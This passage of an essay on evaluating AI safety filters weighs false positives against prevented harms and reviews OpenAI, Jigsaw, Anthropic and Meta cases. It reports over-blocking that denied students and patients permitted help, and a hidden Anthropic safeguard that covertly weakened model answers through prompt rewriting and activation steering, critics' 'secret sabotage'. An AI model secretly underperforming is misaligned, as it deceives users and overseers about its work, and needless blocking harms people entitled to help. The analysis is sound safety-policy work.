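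The invented owner sets a review six months after launch and every six months from then on. The filter fails if any of these is true:

- It causes more than 200 false positives for each harmful answer it prevents.
- It flags fewer than 85% of planted requests in two consecutive months.
- Somebody finds a universal jailbreak that engineers can't fix within 30 days.

After a failure, the owner can no longer keep the filter unchanged, but doesn't automatically have to remove it. The owner must choose one of the other five options and give reasons.

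Someone outside the team that built the filter should decide whether to keep, repair or retire it. This person needs the authority to overrule that team, access to the raw results, and responsibility for complaints as well as misuse. A manager responsible only for misuse will nearly always keep the filter, and one responsible only for customer growth will remove it too quickly.

If removal looks right, the owner tries it on part of the traffic first. For a random 5% of accounts, the invented filter stops acting for 30 days but keeps recording its decisions. Assigning whole accounts prevents the filter from acting on one of a user's requests and not on the next. The trial covers about 1.5 million exchanges and should produce about 1,635 recorded flags. Users would avoid about 1,500 false positives and receive about 15 harmful answers that the filter would have stopped. The number of harmful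 answers could be higher, because somebody who gets one may ask for more.

Fifteen such answers might be acceptable if the filter blocks insults. If it blocks help with growing a pathogen, the owner should replay old requests in a closed environment instead of running a live trial. A replay measures what the model would have answered, but not how users would have behaved afterwards.

The owner also needs to be able to restore the filter, so engineers keep its weights, threshold and software, and practise switching it on again before the trial begins. The owner in the example ends the trial early if reviewers find more than 30 harmful answers among the recorded flags, twice the expected number. After a full removal, the filter should run in shadow mode for a few more months so that somebody still sees some of the harmful answers that get through.

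Finally, the owner should record the criterion, the results, the decision, who made it, any objections, and the conditions for bringing the filter back. Otherwise, a new manager who reads about a harmful answer may restore the filter without knowing how many false positives it caused. Even a justified removal will let through some harm, and the record helps people judge the decision by what was known at the time.

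### The decision for the invented filter

In the owner's replay, the protected model refused 80 of the day's 90 catches by itself, so the filter prevents 10 harmful answers a day and produces 100 false positives for each one. If the only options were to keep the filter or remove it, the owner would keep it when preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding 100 false positives.

Moving the threshold gives better options. The table assumes that one in nine catches prevents an answer at every threshold. It shows the filter's daily net benefit, measured in false positives, as the harm of a miss (R) changes:

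net benefit = answers prevented × R − false positives

| Harm of a miss (R) | Threshold 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 (current) | 0.4 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −67 | −356 | −950 | −3,947 | Remove |
| 50 | 233 | 44 | −500 | −3,472 | Raise to 0.9 |
| 200 | 1,233 | 1,378 | 1,000 | −1,889 | Raise to 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 6,567 | 8,489 | 9,000 | 6,556 | Keep |
| 10,000 | 66,567 | 88,489 | 99,000 | 101,556 | Lower to 0.4 |

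Removal has a net benefit of zero, so it is the best choice only when every other figure in the row is negative. That happens when a miss does less harm than about 15 false positives. If R is 50, the current filter does more harm than good, but removing it would still be a mistake, because at a threshold of 0.9 it would prevent six or seven answers a day and cause only 100 false positives.

Narrowing the filter's scope might do better still. Of the 1,000 false positives, 700 fall inside the safety margin. Suppose engineers could retrain the filter to allow those exchanges and still prevent 9 of the 10 answers. With 300 false positives and an R of 200, the net benefit would be 1,500, more than at any threshold in the table. The owner can't know whether retraining would work this well without trying it, so raising the threshold is a sensible first step.

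Only a threshold of 0.5 meets the written requirement. An owner who chooses a different threshold has to change the requirement first and explain why, or the next reviewers won't be able to rely on the requirement.

The figure of 10 prevented answers is also uncertain. A replay of only 90 catches is consistent with about 6 to 17 prevented answers, or between about 60 and 180 false positives for each one. Replaying a month of catches would narrow this range enough to settle a close decision, but it would not change the decision of an owner whose R is 10,000.

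### Two detectors that their owners withdrew

OpenAI released a detector of AI-written text on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July. The detector looked for AI authorship rather than dangerous content, but like a safety classifier, it could miss what it was meant to catch or flag text it should have passed. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the detector caught 26% of AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult English set and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI later added a notice to the post giving the detector's "low rate of accuracy" as the reason for withdrawing it.

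If a teacher had checked 100 essays, 10 of them written by AI, a detector performing as it did in that test would have caught two or three of the 10 and wrongly flagged about eight of the 90 written by students. Only about a quarter of the flagged essays would have been AI-written. If OpenAI had required most flagged texts to be AI-written under those conditions, the detector would have failed before launch.

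OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses, warned users not to rely on the detector as their main evidence, and released it partly to learn whether imperfect tools were useful. That can be a good reason to launch a weak filter, but an experiment needs an end date and a measure of success. The notice includes no new error rates, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI learned in those six months.

Google's Jigsaw unit will shut down Perspective, its toxicity scorer. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because demand for a separate tool has fallen as AI has improved and because Jigsaw's own mission has changed, not because the scorer was inaccurate. It won't help users move to another service, although it notes that Perspective inspired other tools.

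Perspective's closing affects researchers who used it to measure toxicity, as well as websites that used it to moderate comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for that kind of research. For example, most of the labels in Harsh and colleagues' comparison of 14 open filters come from Perspective's scores. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to use it to score new prompts for that test. An owner who plans to retire a filter should find out who uses its scores as a measurement, give them time to run the old and new tools side by side, and release the model if that is safe.

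### Repairs at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic took several weeks to repair Fable 5's biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, described harmless uses in more detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls this a rewrite rather than a removal. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained much less than students and patients.

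Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing, but it doesn't report recall for either version. It could measure recall by running both versions on the same set of forbidden exchanges. It may well have done so when it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful content. Publishing the two recall figures would reveal little to attackers.

Within two days of Fable 5's launch, protests had already led Anthropic to change a different safeguard, the hidden one that weakened answers about developing frontier language models. That safeguard's methods included rewriting the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations, according to the system card quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

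Much of the criticism was about the secrecy. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the hidden restriction "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised and replaced the restriction with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation, which describes a real trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives, but nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim about false positives. The policy change softened the safeguard's action but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop altogether.

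Meta published more evidence than Anthropic did in either case, although its filters check posts on Facebook and Instagram rather than an AI model's answers. On 7 January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that filters that had looked for any violation would focus on illegal and severe ones. Meta would act on other violations only after someone reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything.

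Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta then audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes while it improved them, raised the thresholds on others, and required several layers of review for some removals. By the end of March, mistakes in the United States had halved.

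Over the same period, the prevalence of most kinds of violating content hardly changed, but two kinds rose on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, partly because of the work to reduce mistakes. That is a relative rise of about 30–50%, though Meta calls both increases small.

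These figures are reasonable evidence that Meta had been removing too much, but they don't show that its filters became more accurate. Meta also acted on less content in many policy areas, and removing half as many posts at the same precision would halve the mistakes. Prevalence is hard to compare because Meta relaxed some of its policies in the same month, and posts that no longer break a rule aren't counted. People may also need more than one quarter to learn what they can now post without having it removed.

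Outside groups disagreed about the cut before these results came out. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. That figure does not estimate how much harm would follow. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and hoped the company would loosen its restrictions evenly rather than only on prominent US political topics.

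Meta has since moved towards replacing some filters. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes trials of more advanced AI systems that should catch more severe violations. Meta's 2025 report had already described language models that outperformed people in some policy areas, but gave no error rates.

### The case against judging a filter by its catches

A filter against a rare catastrophe may be valuable even if it never catches anything. If people make a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon once every ten years on average, even a perfect filter has a 74% chance of catching nothing in its first three years. An owner would therefore be wrong to remove it for lack of results.

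This is a good argument against judging a filter by its catches, but it doesn't show that a given filter is worth having, since a useless one would catch nothing either. The owner has to judge the filter on planted requests and red-team results, and estimate the harm with a threat model like the one in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. If the filter fails those tests, simply removing it could make things worse, so the owner should restrict access to the model until something better is ready.

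Developers also have to weigh the possible catastrophe against harm that is harder to see. Anthropic believes AI's greatest benefits could come in biology and medicine, where Fable 5's filter blocked the most at launch. A blocked question might delay a treatment, and no test of the filter would show how many patients were affected. Anthropic defends its broad launch filter by saying the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. That justifies a temporary filter, but the justification weakens as the company gets time to build a better one.

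Deterrence is harder to measure. If people know that a service has a strong filter, some won't try to misuse it, and the filter's catches won't include the attempts they never made. Secretly turning the filter off for a trial wouldn't reveal this effect, because people who believe it is on would behave as before. The owner could publicly remove a filter for a less serious harm and see whether attempts rise, but the result might not carry over to people planning something worse.

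Deterrence also lasts only as long as people believe the filter works. If somebody publishes an easy bypass, deterrence could end in a day, even if the filter's recall on ordinary requests stays the same. Anthropic argued in 2025 that few people would have a reason to look for jailbreaks, partly because its classifiers covered a small number of uses and legitimate users could apply for exemptions. By the same reasoning, a filter that often wrongly blocks students and doctors gives many harmless people a reason to look for a bypass, and one of them may publish it.

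In a layered defence, each filter can look nearly redundant when measured separately. Suppose a service has two filters that each catch 90 of 100 forbidden exchanges, including 85 that both catch. Removing either filter alone loses only 5 catches, but removing both loses all 95. An owner could therefore measure each filter correctly and still make a serious mistake by removing both.

The remedy is to remove one layer at a time and measure the whole system again before removing the next. Redundant layers are also useful when another layer stops working. Anthropic treated any period when its output classifiers were down as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was publicly available. But every layer adds false positives, so the possibility that another layer will fail can't justify an unlimited number of filters.

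### Why weak filters survive

A filter can stay in use after the good reasons for keeping it are gone, because missed misuse and false flags affect different people. If a manager removes the filter and someone misuses the model, people will know who made the decision. If the manager keeps it, the 1,000 people it wrongly flags each day will mostly rephrase their questions or go elsewhere. Few will complain, and none will know how many others were wrongly flagged.

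Monitoring plans can contain the same bias. Anthropic's 2025 report lists seven things to watch after launch, including jailbreaks, leaked credentials and gaps between products. The list omits false positives, and every response the report suggests would strengthen the safeguards or the bounty programme. That is natural because the report was written to show that the safeguards are strong enough, but a company that followed only this plan would have no reason to loosen a filter. Anthropic did loosen its biology filter, after two months of public complaints from users.

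Raw counts can also make a poor filter look effective. Readers may take 32,700 flags in a monthly report to mean 32,700 prevented harms, but the invented filter prevents about 300. The team that builds the filter usually writes that report, and the team's budget may depend on the larger number.

An expiry date would counteract some of this. The filter would switch off at its review date unless somebody outside the team that built it signed a statement that it still met its criterion. That default would be too dangerous for a filter against catastrophic harm, because a missed review could leave the model unprotected. Such a filter should stay on after a missed review, but the company should not be able to release its next model until somebody has done the tests.
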